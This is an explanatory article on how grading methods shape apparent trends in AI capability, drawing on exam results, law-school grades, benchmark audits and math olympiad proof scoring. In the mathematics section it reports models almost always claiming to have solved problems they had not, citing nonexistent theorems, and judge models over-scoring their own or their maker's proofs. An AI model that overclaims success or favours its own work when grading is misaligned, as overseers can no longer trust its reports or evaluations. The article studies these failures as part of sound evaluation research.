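# How grading format shapes apparent trends in AI capability across model generations

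## How AI answers are scored, and what a score contains

Researchers and companies compare AI models by running them on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, and publishing the scores. The trend in scores across successive models is the usual evidence that AI has improved at some kind of work or has stopped improving. In machine-scored tasks, a fixed program marks the answer, which may be a multiple-choice selection, a number, or code that must pass automated tests. In rubric-graded tasks, a person or a language model marks an open-ended answer, such as an essay, a proof, or a legal memo, against written criteria called a rubric.

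Scores on machine-scored tasks have often risen faster than scores on rubric-graded ones. The models may have improved more on machine-scored tasks, but the difference could also come from the grading, because every score depends partly on the grader, the person, program or language model that assigned it.

### Four ways to score an answer

The simplest way to score an AI's answer is to check it against a fixed answer key. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, uses this method. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and gets 1 point if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Only the final answer counts, so a lucky guess earns the point and a nearly complete solution with an arithmetic slip earns nothing.

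For software tasks, a test suite takes the place of an answer key. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problem reports from open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the model gets the report and the code but not the tests. Its change must pass tests that failed on the original code, as well as tests that passed before and should still pass. A change that fails any of these tests gets no credit, and the readability of the code doesn't affect the score.

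Human graders with a rubric can score answers that have no answer key. *Can AI Provide Useful Holistic Essay Scoring?* draws on a field trial in which 18 raters, mostly teachers and graduate students, scored school history essays from 1 to 6. They trained for three hours on sample papers. Two raters scored each essay, and a third scored it if the first two scores were more than a point apart. Researchers also use human graders to assess AI output. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged individual points from AI-written and human-written peer reviews for correctness, significance and evidence. Only someone who knows the field can judge whether a criticism of a paper is right and whether it matters. Human grading takes time and money, and graders differ from one another.

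In a pairwise comparison the grader sees two answers together and picks the better one. Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two models, turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, as Arena's *FAQ* describes. Each model gets one number for its strength, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their numbers:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

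When two answers are compared, equal strengths give each a 50% chance of being preferred, and a difference of 1 gives the stronger one a 73% chance. Graders find comparing two answers easier than scoring each alone. *PersEvalBench* (2026) tested judge models (language models used as graders) on 403 pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair made appropriate use of what the system knew about the user and the other did not. When the judge models scored each answer alone from 1 to 5, they gave the better answer a higher score in 63.0% of pairs and tied the two in 35.9%. When they saw both answers together, they chose the better one 89.0% of the time.

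However, a comparison doesn't measure how good either answer is. Adding the same amount to every model's strength doesn't change the votes the formula predicts, so both answers in a pair could be excellent or both useless. The order in which the answers are shown also affects the result. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), four judge models compared 12 systems with a common baseline, and the bias from presentation order was 1.23 times as large as the median difference the comparison was meant to detect. The standard remedy is to show each pair in both orders.

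Judge models can also mark single answers against a rubric, and they can mark far more of them than a human panel could. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judge models mark school essays in Portuguese and English, in more than 110,000 calls. But a judge model given the right criteria can still miss an error that should decide the grade. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, reports a Polish study of a public-procurement exam. The judge model was given the human committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, and it gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for cardinal errors.

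### Quality, severity and error

A simple model is enough to show how the grader gets into the trend:

score = quality of the work − severity of the grader + random error

Severity is a grader's constant tendency to score lower than other graders on the same work. A lenient grader has negative severity. Random error is the part of a score that would have been different on another day, due to factors such as a grader's tiredness or the randomness in a language model's output.

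Suppose grader A marks 100 answers from an older model. Their quality averages 70, A takes off 5 points, and the average score is about 65. A year later, grader B marks 100 answers from a newer model. Their quality averages 76, but B takes off 11 points, so the average score is again about 65. The scores show no improvement, although the newer model's answers are 6 points better. If B had marked the older model's answers and A the newer model's, the averages would have been 59 and 71, a gain of 12 points, twice the real one.

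Marking more answers reduces only random error. If that error has a standard deviation of 10 points on a single mark, it shrinks to 1 point in an average of 100 marks and to 0.1 in an average of 10,000. Severity is part of every mark, so averaging does not reduce it. The difference between the two averages equals the change in quality minus the change in severity, and that difference alone is not enough to work out either change. Separating them requires more information, such as both graders' marks on the same set of old answers.

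This can happen even when the grader stays the same. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that a rater's severity can change over time and needs monitoring. Such a change is called grader drift when the written rubric stays the same. Rubric drift is a change in the criteria, or in what graders take them to mean. For example, graders may expect more of a "well argued" essay after reading a few hundred competent ones by language models. Later sections cover how large these shifts are in practice, for people and for judge models.

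The formula also leaves out some ways a score can fail to track quality. One is the ceiling effect, where work that already earns the top mark cannot score higher by improving. In *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark on forming hypotheses, between 95% and 98% of rubric marks in the scientific domains were 4 or higher on a scale of 1 to 5. The models' average marks differed by less than a point, while their ratings from pairwise comparison differed by hundreds of points. The wider spread does not prove large differences in quality, since the two scales have different units. But when nearly all marks are 4 or higher, the rubric leaves the next generation of models very little room to show a gain.

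Graders may also avoid the ends of a scale, which testing specialists call central tendency, and this makes real differences look smaller. Another bias is halo, where one overall impression affects every sub-score. A grader who likes an essay's style may also mark up its evidence and structure. Five sub-scores given this way carry much less information than five separate findings would. Sunkavalli found that having a judge model score each criterion in a separate call cut halo by half.

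### Reliability and agreement

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in quality. In the notation that Peh and colleagues use, an observed score X is a true score T plus error E, and

reliability = variance of T / variance of X

If real differences contribute a variance of 80 and error contributes 20, reliability is 0.80. Reliability depends on the particular set of answers as much as on the grader. If the models become more alike, so that real differences contribute only 20, the same grader making the same errors has a reliability of 0.50.

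A more detailed version, generalisability theory, has separate error terms for tasks and raters. Its usual coefficient for comparing test takers leaves out each rater's constant severity, because a harsh rater lowers everyone's marks equally when all test takers face the same raters. The coefficient therefore suits comparisons within one round of marking, but a high value this year does not show that the marks can be compared with last year's marks from other raters.

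Agreement is how often, or how closely, two graders give the same work the same score. Percentage agreement simply counts matches, and it can flatter. Take two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random, without reading them. They will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with the formula that *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives as

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement that chance would produce. The two random graders get a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. The correction can be large. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), the judge model with the best kappa on one widely used benchmark matched human verdicts 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51.

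Plain kappa treats marks of 5 and 6 as the same level of disagreement as marks of 1 and 6. Quadratic weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a two-point gap is penalised four times as heavily as a one-point gap. The choice of statistic can change the measured agreement considerably. For the school history essays above, two human raters gave the same mark 51% of the time and came within a point 92% of the time. Their kappa was 0.36, which is "fair" by a common rule of thumb, but their weighted kappa (with a different weighting from the quadratic one) was 0.79, which is "substantial".

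These numbers mean little without a human baseline, so *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares each judge model's agreement with human experts to the experts' agreement with one another.

High values can also hide a difference in severity completely. Here are two graders marking the same five essays from 1 to 6:

| Essay | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
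| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |
| **Average** | **4.0** | **3.0** |

The two graders rank the essays identically, and their marks have a correlation of 1. They never give the same mark, so percentage agreement is 0 and plain kappa is slightly negative, at −0.19. Quadratic weighted kappa is still 0.80, because their disagreements are small compared with the spread of the essays' marks. If A marked last year's answers and B marked this year's, scores would drop by a full point even if the quality of the work had not changed. Readers of a paper that reported only the correlation or the weighted kappa would not know that the change of grader had caused the drop.

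Human graders' marks can correlate even when one grader is consistently more generous. Thomas Eckes, in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), analysed marks from a German language exam with a four-level scale. Two trained raters, 13 and 03, had 21 essays in common. Their marks correlated at 0.66, but they gave the same mark to only 24% of the essays, and Rater 03 was more generous in all 16 disagreements. Correlation also misses differences in severity between judge models. Sunkavalli found that 12 models had similar correlations with human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56, but differed in severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale.

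Eckes adds a caution in the other direction. Two equally harsh raters will agree beautifully, and both will be wrong about the level.

### Separating the grader from the work

Testing specialists deal with severity by estimating it together with quality. The standard tool is the many-facet Rasch model:

ln(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − β − α − τₖ

- Pₖ is the probability that the grader gives the answer mark k on some criterion, and Pₖ₋₁ the probability of the next mark down. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds between them, in units called logits.
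- θ is the quality of the answer (in an exam, the candidate's proficiency).
- β is the difficulty of the criterion.
- α is the severity of the grader.
- τₖ is the difficulty of the step from mark k − 1 to mark k.

Suppose a grader of average severity, with α = 0, is equally likely to give an answer a 3 or a 4. For a grader one logit more severe, the odds of a 4 rather than a 3 fall from 1 to about 0.37, so when the mark is one of those two, it is a 4 about 27% of the time. Once a program has estimated all the terms, it can calculate a "fair score", the mark the answer would have got from a grader of average severity. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits the same model to ratings of summaries by people and language models.

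The method needs some answers to be marked by more than one grader. In the German exam, two raters marked each essay, and one rater also marked two essays from each of the other 17 raters' piles, which put all 18 on one scale. If an old grader marks only the old model's answers and a new grader marks only the new model's, the formula cannot separate the difference between the graders from the difference between the models. Adding 1 to θ for every new answer and 1 to α for the new grader leaves every predicted mark unchanged. This is the same problem as with the two batches, and no statistical refinement will solve it without shared answers.

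### Errors in machine scoring

A program grades consistently, but its answer key can contain mistakes. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, are invalid. After revision, the model DeepSeek-R1 moved from third-lowest place to second-highest. An error rate of 5% matters when the leading models' scores differ by less than that. Harder benchmarks can have higher error rates. Epoch AI's June 2026 update of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of its problems.

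In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) traced errors that later benchmarks had copied unchanged from earlier ones, along with questions that have no single defensible answer. To find wrong answer keys, they look for questions where stronger models match the key less often than weaker ones, which means that scores on those questions fall as models improve.

Test suites can reject correct code and accept incomplete code. One SWE-bench Verified task asks for a fix to a tool that draws diagrams of code, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task never mentions, so a correct fix under any other name fails. OpenAI found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it audited, though it had picked problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently, so the rate for the whole benchmark is surely lower. OpenAI's *Separating signal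 from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken, some because the tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix passes.

A wider audit suggests that simple answers are still the safest to score. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major issues in 25.7% of them. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics, where most answers are numbers, and 38.4% in professional work. The audit was automated, so the ranking of fields is probably more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

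A grading program should give the same result if it runs the same tests on the same code in the same environment two years later, so the severity term cannot change between model generations as long as the benchmark stays the same. After a correction to the answer key, such as Epoch AI's, old scores cannot be compared with new ones until someone re-runs the old models or re-marks their answers. The program may also measure only a narrow quality. A correct final number does not establish that the model could write a valid proof, and a project's maintainers may still reject code that passes every test.

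## School and professional exams: multiple choice rose while essay marks stayed flat

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published with the model's release in March 2023, compares GPT-4 with the previous model, GPT-3.5, on more than 30 exams and coding tests. The results are an early and clear case of machine-scored marks rising while essay marks stayed flat.

| Exam | Format | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
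| GRE Quantitative (130–170) | multiple choice | 147 | 163 |
| GRE Verbal (130–170) | multiple choice | 154 | 169 |
| LSAT | multiple choice | 149 | 163 |
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | half multiple choice, half essays | 213 | 298 |
| AP Calculus BC (1–5) | mixed | 1 | 4 |
| AP English Language (1–5) | mixed | 2 | 2 |
| AP English Literature (1–5) | mixed | 2 | 2 |
| GRE Writing (0–6) | essays only | 4 | 4 |

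The GRE (Graduate Record Examination) is an admissions test for graduate study, and the LSAT is the one for law school. Many US states require lawyers to pass the bar exam to get a license. American high-school students take AP (Advanced Placement) exams in individual subjects.

Journalists noticed the flat rows at once. In the Semafor news article *Here's how GPT-4 scored on the GRE, LSAT, AP English*, Capelouto (2023) wrote that GPT-4 "didn't do great on tests related to writing". Capelouto also quoted Rumman Chowdhury, an expert in responsible uses of AI, who took the results to show that the model was "incapable of abstract creativity". A GRE essay is weak evidence for this, because it tests whether the writer can take a position and defend it.

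From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, AP exam grades rose less often in subjects with formal essays. GPT-3.5 already had the top grade of 5 in three of the 15 subjects, so those could not show a gain. Five of the other 12 included formal essays, and the grade stayed the same in three of them: the two English exams and World History. GPT-4 got a higher grade in all seven subjects without formal essays. But some machine-scored results also showed little or no improvement. GPT-4's rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, was still below the 5th percentile, and its score on the AMC 10, a school mathematics competition, fell from 36 to 30.

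### How OpenAI graded the essays

For most multiple-choice exams, OpenAI obtained two versions, adjusted its method on one, and ran the other once for the final score. It made no such adjustments for written answers because expert grading took too long. Each model answered each written question once, with a simple prompt and a best-guess setting for output randomness.

GPT-4 gets about 71% of the multiple-choice half of the bar exam right when the prompt contains only the question, and nearly 80% when the prompt includes worked examples, a difference of about 14 points on the exam's own scale. Nobody knows how much trying different prompts would have changed the essay scores. OpenAI included one high-scoring GRE essay in the prompt so that the model would not write something unnaturally short. The company used the same sample for the AP essays, which set different tasks.

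One or two outside contractors with relevant grading experience marked each formal essay. Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues (2023), in *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays*, objected that OpenAI had not reported how many answers got a second mark or how well the graders agreed. OpenAI also published only overall exam scores, not the essays or their marks on each criterion. So outsiders can't re-mark GPT-3.5's essays alongside GPT-4's to check whether the contractors missed an improvement.

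The written answers also came from an unfinished version of GPT-4, dated February 23, while most of the multiple-choice answers came from a version dated March 1. This is probably the least important problem, since the versions were only a week apart.

### Why the AP English grades say little about essays

AP exams have only five grades, and each covers a wide range of students. A 2 in English Language, for example, covers the 14th to the 44th percentile. GPT-4 could have risen by almost 30 percentile points and still received a 2.

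The AP English exams also include multiple choice. According to College Board's *Exam Overview*, multiple choice counts for 45% of the English Language score and three essays for the other 55%. GPT-4 did surprisingly badly on the multiple-choice questions, getting 51.1% right in English Language and 69.1% in English Literature, compared with 96.0% in Psychology and 98.2% in World History. If the weights apply directly, GPT-4 lost 22 of the 100 available points in English Language on multiple choice alone. Its overall score of 2 is therefore partly due to poor multiple-choice results.

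AP US History shows how the combined grade can mislead. GPT-4 got a 5 with the images in the questions and a 4 without them. GPT-3.5 also got a 4. OpenAI put the images in the written section into words, had GPT-4 answer that section once, and used the same marks for both runs. The one-grade difference between the runs therefore came entirely from multiple choice, and it would be wrong to read the 5 as progress in writing history essays.

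That leaves GRE Writing as the only pure essay result in the table. OpenAI also had contractors grade answers to three SAT essay prompts, but the table has no row for the SAT essay.

### How large a gain could GRE Writing have shown?

GRE Writing is a noisier test than the other two parts of the GRE. ETS, the organisation that runs it, gives a reliability of 0.76 for Writing, 0.87 for Verbal and 0.94 for Quantitative. It also publishes a standard error for the difference between two scores, and advises doubling it to decide whether the difference is likely to be real:

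| GRE section | Gain needed to exceed error | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | more than 7.4 | 16 |
| Verbal | more than 9.0 | 15 |
| Writing | more than 1.16 | 0 |

GRE Writing scores go up in half points, so GPT-4 would have needed to rise from 4 to 5.5 to meet the threshold. That would have moved it from the middle of the field to nearly the top, where only 3.0% of business applicants and 7.3% of humanities applicants score 5.5 or 6. The threshold estimate is fairly stable. The previous year's figures, in ETS's *Reliability and Standard Error of Measurement*, give a threshold of 1.22, and Newsom (2025) cites a separate reliability estimate of 0.78.

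ETS's numbers are for a single essay, but OpenAI's models wrote two, one on an issue and one on an argument. If the errors in the two essays are independent, the threshold falls to 1.16/√2, or about 0.82, so a rise from 4 to 5 would have exceeded it. Even then, the measurement could rule out a large improvement in essay writing but not a moderate one.

More graders would not have helped much, at least if the contractors were as consistent as ETS's own raters. Two ratings of the same GRE essay agree about 97% of the time, but the reliability is only 0.76. Most of the error must therefore come from sources other than disagreement between raters, such as the topic or how well the writer performed that day, and reducing it requires more essays.

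### What happened with 200 essays per model

*Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment* (Zhong, Hao and colleagues, 2024) used a larger sample. It had ten models write 100 essays on each of two GRE topics. Professional GRE raters marked the essays from 0 to 6 without knowing that any came from an AI. The study also scored them with e-rater, the automated scorer that ETS uses for the real exam.

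| Model | Average from human raters | Average from e-rater |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2023) | 4.42 | 5.00 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 4.53 | 5.01 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 4.67 | 5.32 |
| Gemini 1.5 (2024) | 4.78 | 5.08 |

Human markers rated GPT-4's essays 0.11 points higher than GPT-3.5's. The spread of the marks implies a margin of error of about 0.11 on that difference, so even with 200 essays per model, the evidence of improvement is borderline. The 0.25-point gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o is well outside the margin, so essay marks were rising, though slowly.

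If someone ran a test as small as OpenAI's by drawing two essays per model at random from these distributions, GPT-4's average mark would be higher than GPT-3.5's 41% of the time, the same 33% of the time, and lower 26% of the time. So a test that small was more likely to show a flat or falling score than a rising one, even if GPT-4 really was the slightly better writer.

However, better measurement doesn't close the gap between the formats. Within most fields of study, the standard deviation of human GRE scores is about 0.9 in Writing and 7 to 11 in Quantitative. GPT-4 therefore gained roughly one and a half to two standard deviations in Quantitative and about an eighth of one in essays. OpenAI's test was far too small to detect an essay gain of that size.

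Only 6.5% of GPT-4o's essays got a 6, the top mark on the human scale, so the ceiling did not limit its average. The scale also showed large differences between models. Llama, an early open model from Meta, averaged 1.82, while Vicuna, a version of it with further training, averaged 3.88. The newer, smaller Llama 3 averaged 4.17.

E-rater's scores show a different trend. They barely differ between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, since more than 90% of the essays from both got a 5, and then rise clearly for GPT-4o. E-rater also ranked GPT-4o above Gemini, while the human raters ranked Gemini higher. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) found that e-rater agreed closely with human raters on GRE essays written by people, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.88, compared with 0.76 for GPT-4 as a grader. But e-rater scores features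 such as grammar, organisation and word length. Zhong and colleagues argue that these work for human essays but fail for AI essays, which have almost perfect language but shallow content.

Other human graders also preferred GPT-4's writing. A week after GPT-4's release, Herbold and colleagues had ChatGPT write short essays on 90 topics with each model and asked German secondary-school teachers to rate them. The teachers rated GPT-4 significantly higher on logical structure, language complexity, vocabulary and text linking. In OpenAI's own report, raters who did not know which model wrote each response preferred GPT-4's on 70.2% of 5,214 user prompts. Most of those prompts were not essay questions, but the responses were open-ended. A flat mark from one or two contractors was therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 had not improved at writing.

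### The bar exam essays did improve

GPT-4 scored 298 on the bar exam, up from 213 for GPT-3.5, and appears to have improved sharply on both the machine-scored multiple-choice half and the half made up of essays and other written tasks. It earned 158 points for multiple choice and 140 for writing. Among first-time test takers, its multiple-choice score would have been at about the 79th percentile, up from about the 6th for GPT-3.5, and its essay score at about the 42nd, up from near the very bottom. These percentiles are estimates, since the exam's publisher releases no official ones.

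OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of bar exam takers was too generous. Its score of 298 is close to the 90th percentile on charts from the February sitting in Illinois, but most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score lower than the usual candidates. The same score is at about the 68th percentile on a July chart and an estimated 62nd percentile among first-time takers. GPT-4's essays, with their marks unchanged, fall to about the 15th percentile when compared only with those of people who passed.

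The essay marks are weaker evidence than the multiple-choice score. OpenAI's collaborators at the legal technology company Casetext and at Stanford's CodeX centre ran the exam. They marked GPT-4's essays by comparing them with good sample answers published by Maryland, but they had no official rubric and had not been trained as bar examiners. The first round of marking was not blind, though independent lawyers later marked some essays blind and gave scores at least as high. The multiple-choice result is much easier to check, and fifty fresh runs gave an average accuracy of 75.6%, against 75.7% in the original test.

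If the graders were just 9 points too lenient, correcting for this would drop GPT-4's essays from the 42nd percentile of first-time takers to the 24th. GPT-4 would still be far above GPT-3.5, provided the same graders were equally lenient with both models. So the bar exam is evidence that essay marks rose, though it can't establish by how much.

### Law-school exams from 2023 to 2026

Law schools offer the longest run of essay marks from professors. The first marks came from the University of Minnesota, where ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, took exams in four courses and graders marked its answers blind in the usual way. It passed all four with an average of C+, according to *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025). It did better on the essays than on the multiple-choice questions, the opposite of what the March 2023 table would suggest. Its essays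 were clearly structured and stated basic rules well, but it often missed the legal issues in a case and its average was below the students' average, as *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026) also notes.

Professors at the University of Maryland then tested a series of OpenAI models on their own final exams and graded them on the same curve as their students. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) gives the results up to spring 2025, and the blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026) covers spring 2026.

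| Model | Exam period | Grades |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | three semesters before spring 2025 | between B+ and D |
| o3 | spring 2025 | three A+, one A, one A−, two B+, one B |
| GPT-5.5 | spring 2026 | two A+, five in the A range, one B+ |

Essay marks did not stay flat after 2023. In three semesters, the best grade rose from B+ to A+ and the worst from D to B. The marking was not fully blind, but only heavy favouritism could explain the difference between GPT-4-turbo's grades and o3's.

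The following year looks like a new plateau. Andrew Blair-Stanek, Donald Tobin and their colleagues conclude that GPT-5.5 did not noticeably outperform o3 and arguably did worse, even with more computation per answer. The ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?* gives the answer "Maybe not".

Eight grades a year are too few to show whether the newer model writes better exams. On a common American scale, where an A+ is worth 4.33 points, an A 4 and a B 3, o3 averages 3.79. GPT-5.5 averages about 3.92 if two of its five grades in the A range were A-minuses. That lead is about what one exam moving from a B to an A would add.

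The case for a decline depends on leaving out two of o3's lowest grades. In Administrative Law, o3's training data ended before the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a central precedent. In Secured Transactions, the professors forgot to give it a key part of the instructions. Without those two exams, o3's average rises to 4.0, above GPT-5.5's. Leaving out Secured Transactions is reasonable, but leaving out Administrative Law is more doubtful, since newer training data is one way a new model can be better. The professors say the apparent plateau may be noise.

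Grading on a curve cancels out changes in a professor's severity, because they affect the students' marks too. But a curved grade depends on how well that year's students do, so if the students improve, an answer of the same quality earns a lower grade. A curve also can't remove a professor's bias for or against answers they know an AI wrote.

GPT-5.5 may also have been tested under somewhat different conditions from o3, if the professors made the changes in 2026 that they had planned after the 2025 round. They planned to have the registrar enter the AI's answers into the normal exam software so that nobody could tell which they were, to give the model the course syllabus, and to tell it to make occasional spelling and grammar mistakes, as hurried students do.

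The grades were also close to their ceiling, since three of o3's eight were already A+. Multiple-choice scores have reached their ceiling too. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* documents a language model's perfect score on an official LSAT, the exam on which GPT-4 had scored 163.

Comparing AI answers with law professors' answers sets a higher bar than comparing them with students'. Boing Boing's *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* describes a Stanford study in which 16 law professors wrote answers to 40 contract law questions and then judged answers without knowing who had written them. The AI's answers won 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons. The professors marked 3.5% of the AI answers as potentially misleading or harmful, compared with 12% of their colleagues' answers. The study used separate questions rather than full exams, and it measured a level of performance,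 not a trend. Professors could test the apparent plateau directly by blindly comparing o3's and GPT-5.5's answers to the same exam.

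## Mathematics: final answers and written proofs

Some mathematics contests grade final answers and others grade written proofs, and both kinds have new problems each year. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 30 problems a year. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark it. Students who do well can go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has six problems. Each requires a full written proof, worth up to 7 points.

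In spring 2025, leading AI models did well on the AIME and badly on the USAMO. Both sets of scores below come from MathArena, a project led from ETH Zurich that tests models on new contests soon after the problems are released. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports the AIME results, and *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports the USAMO results. Each model tried every problem four times.

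| Model | AIME 2025 | USAMO 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 89% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 25% |
| o3 | 89% | 22% |
| o4-mini | 92% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 70% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 53% | 4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49% | 4% |
| QwQ-32B | 66% | 3% |
| o3-mini | 87% | 2% |

The strangest row is the last one. OpenAI's o3-mini beat the 84% that marks the top 1% of human AIME entrants, then earned 0.9 points out of 42 for its proofs. (Two more models, Grok 3 and o1-pro, also took the USAMO and scored below 5%.)

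But proof scores rose quickly once they started to improve. From its first version to its second, DeepSeek-R1 went from 70% to 89% on the AIME and from 5% to 30% on the USAMO. From o3-mini to o4-mini, the AIME score rose by 5 points while the proof score went from 2% to 19%. By then AIME scores had little room left to rise compared with proof scores.

### How four experts marked the 2025 proofs

Petrov and colleagues used four judges, each a former member of a national olympiad team or a finalist in the selection for one. Two judges marked each problem independently. The USAMO publishes no marking scheme, so the judges wrote their own, with points for partial progress. In Problem 1, a formula for each digit of a number earned 1 point and the main step of the argument earned 3. The judges also practised on three problems from the year before.

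The judges marked six of the eleven models without knowing which was which. They marked the other five later, without full anonymity, including all four models that scored above 5%. This is a real weakness, but it probably didn't matter much. The May version of R1 got full marks on Problem 1 in all four attempts, and for bias to explain that, two judges would have had to accept four bad proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) also found a similar level of performance when other experts marked proofs by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the same R1 on 145 contest problems. Even the strongest model earned 6 or 7 points on fewer than 30% of them.

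Some of the later models may have seen the problems in training. If so, it helped them very little, since the four best models all scored close to zero on four of the six problems.

For each failed proof, the judges recorded the first serious error. The most common was flawed logic, such as a step with no justification. Models also called crucial steps trivial, or checked a pattern in a few small cases and declared it true in general. They often tried the same wrong strategy in all four attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems that the judges could not find. The models' arithmetic was mostly correct. They almost always claimed to have solved the problem, whereas human contestants usually know when they haven't.

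Some of these failures seem to come from final-answer training, which rewards a model for putting the right answer in a box. On Problem 5, QwQ-32B correctly found that every even number satisfies the condition. It then concluded that the answer had to be a single integer and boxed 2.

### Was it the format or the difficulty?

The AIME is a qualifying round for the USAMO and has easier problems, so models would have scored lower on the USAMO even if it had asked only for numbers. Hard problems can also push scores on a machine-scored test close to zero. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) describe Apex, a set of 12 final-answer problems from 2025 contests. They chose problems that four leading models had failed in all four attempts, so the initial score was zero by design. The best models have since reached 80%.

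Proofs are also less forgiving of small errors. Suppose a proof has 15 steps and a model gets each step right 80% of the time. If errors are independent, the whole proof is right 3.5% of the time. At 98% per step, it is right 74% of the time. Steady improvement in single steps can therefore look like a plateau followed by a leap, even if the graders never change. (Partial credit softens this somewhat.)

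Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* makes a similar point about the actual models. It argues that in March 2025 models like o3-mini already had much of the "raw material" for solving many USAMO problems, and could probably solve them with minor improvements. The scores below 5% accurately measured how many proofs the models could finish, but were a poor guide to how soon they would finish more.

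### From 5% to 95% in a year

According to Dekoninck and colleagues, the best model released before USAMO 2025 scored just below 5% on it. On USAMO 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 95.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.4%. GPT-5.5 later reached 98.2%. The graders changed several times along the way:

| Contest | Graders | Best score in MathArena's tests |
|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2025 | four human experts | 30% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | human experts | 38% |
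| Putnam 2025, for US undergraduates | the contest's own graders | 86% |
| USAMO 2026 | three judge models, then human review | 98% |

The way people run a model can affect its score as much as who marks its work. GPT-5 got its 38% by writing 32 proofs per problem and selecting the one it rated best. One judge looked at some of the unselected proofs and guessed that scores would have dropped below 10% without this selection. Yet Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition* reported that two companies, including Google, announced scores of 35 out of 42, or 83%, for their own systems on the same six problems.

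For USAMO 2026, MathArena replaced its human judges with a jury of models. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted a rubric for each problem from several reference solutions. The team rewrote large parts of most rubrics because some drafts were too rigid to allow even minor variations on a valid approach. Gemini also put every proof into a standard layout. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then each marked every proof, and could run code to check calculations.

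If the three marks were within two points of each other, the lowest one counted. The team had intended a one-point limit, but a bug made it two. If the marks were further apart, each judge read all three assessments and marked again, and the lowest new mark counted. The team used the lowest mark because judge models tend to be too generous. Finally, people reviewed every solution.

The table shows three models' scores after that review, and how many percentage points too high (+) or too low (−) the jury and each single judge had been:

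| Proofs by | Score after human review | Jury | Gemini alone | Claude alone | GPT-5.4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 0 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | −0.6 | +11.3 | +6.0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | −0.6 | +19.1 | +11.9 | 0 |

Judge models can favour their own work. Claude gave its own proofs 12 points too many and Gemini's only 6 too many, which may be favouritism. Gemini gave its own proofs 11 points too many but Claude's 19 too many, so its errors came from leniency towards weak proofs rather than favouritism. GPT-5.4 scored every model's proofs almost exactly right, including its own. Favouritism was clearer in the 2025 experiment, where o4-mini marked the USAMO 2025 proofs and gave OpenAI's four models an average of 8.5 points too many out of 42, compared with 2.8 too many for the other seven models.

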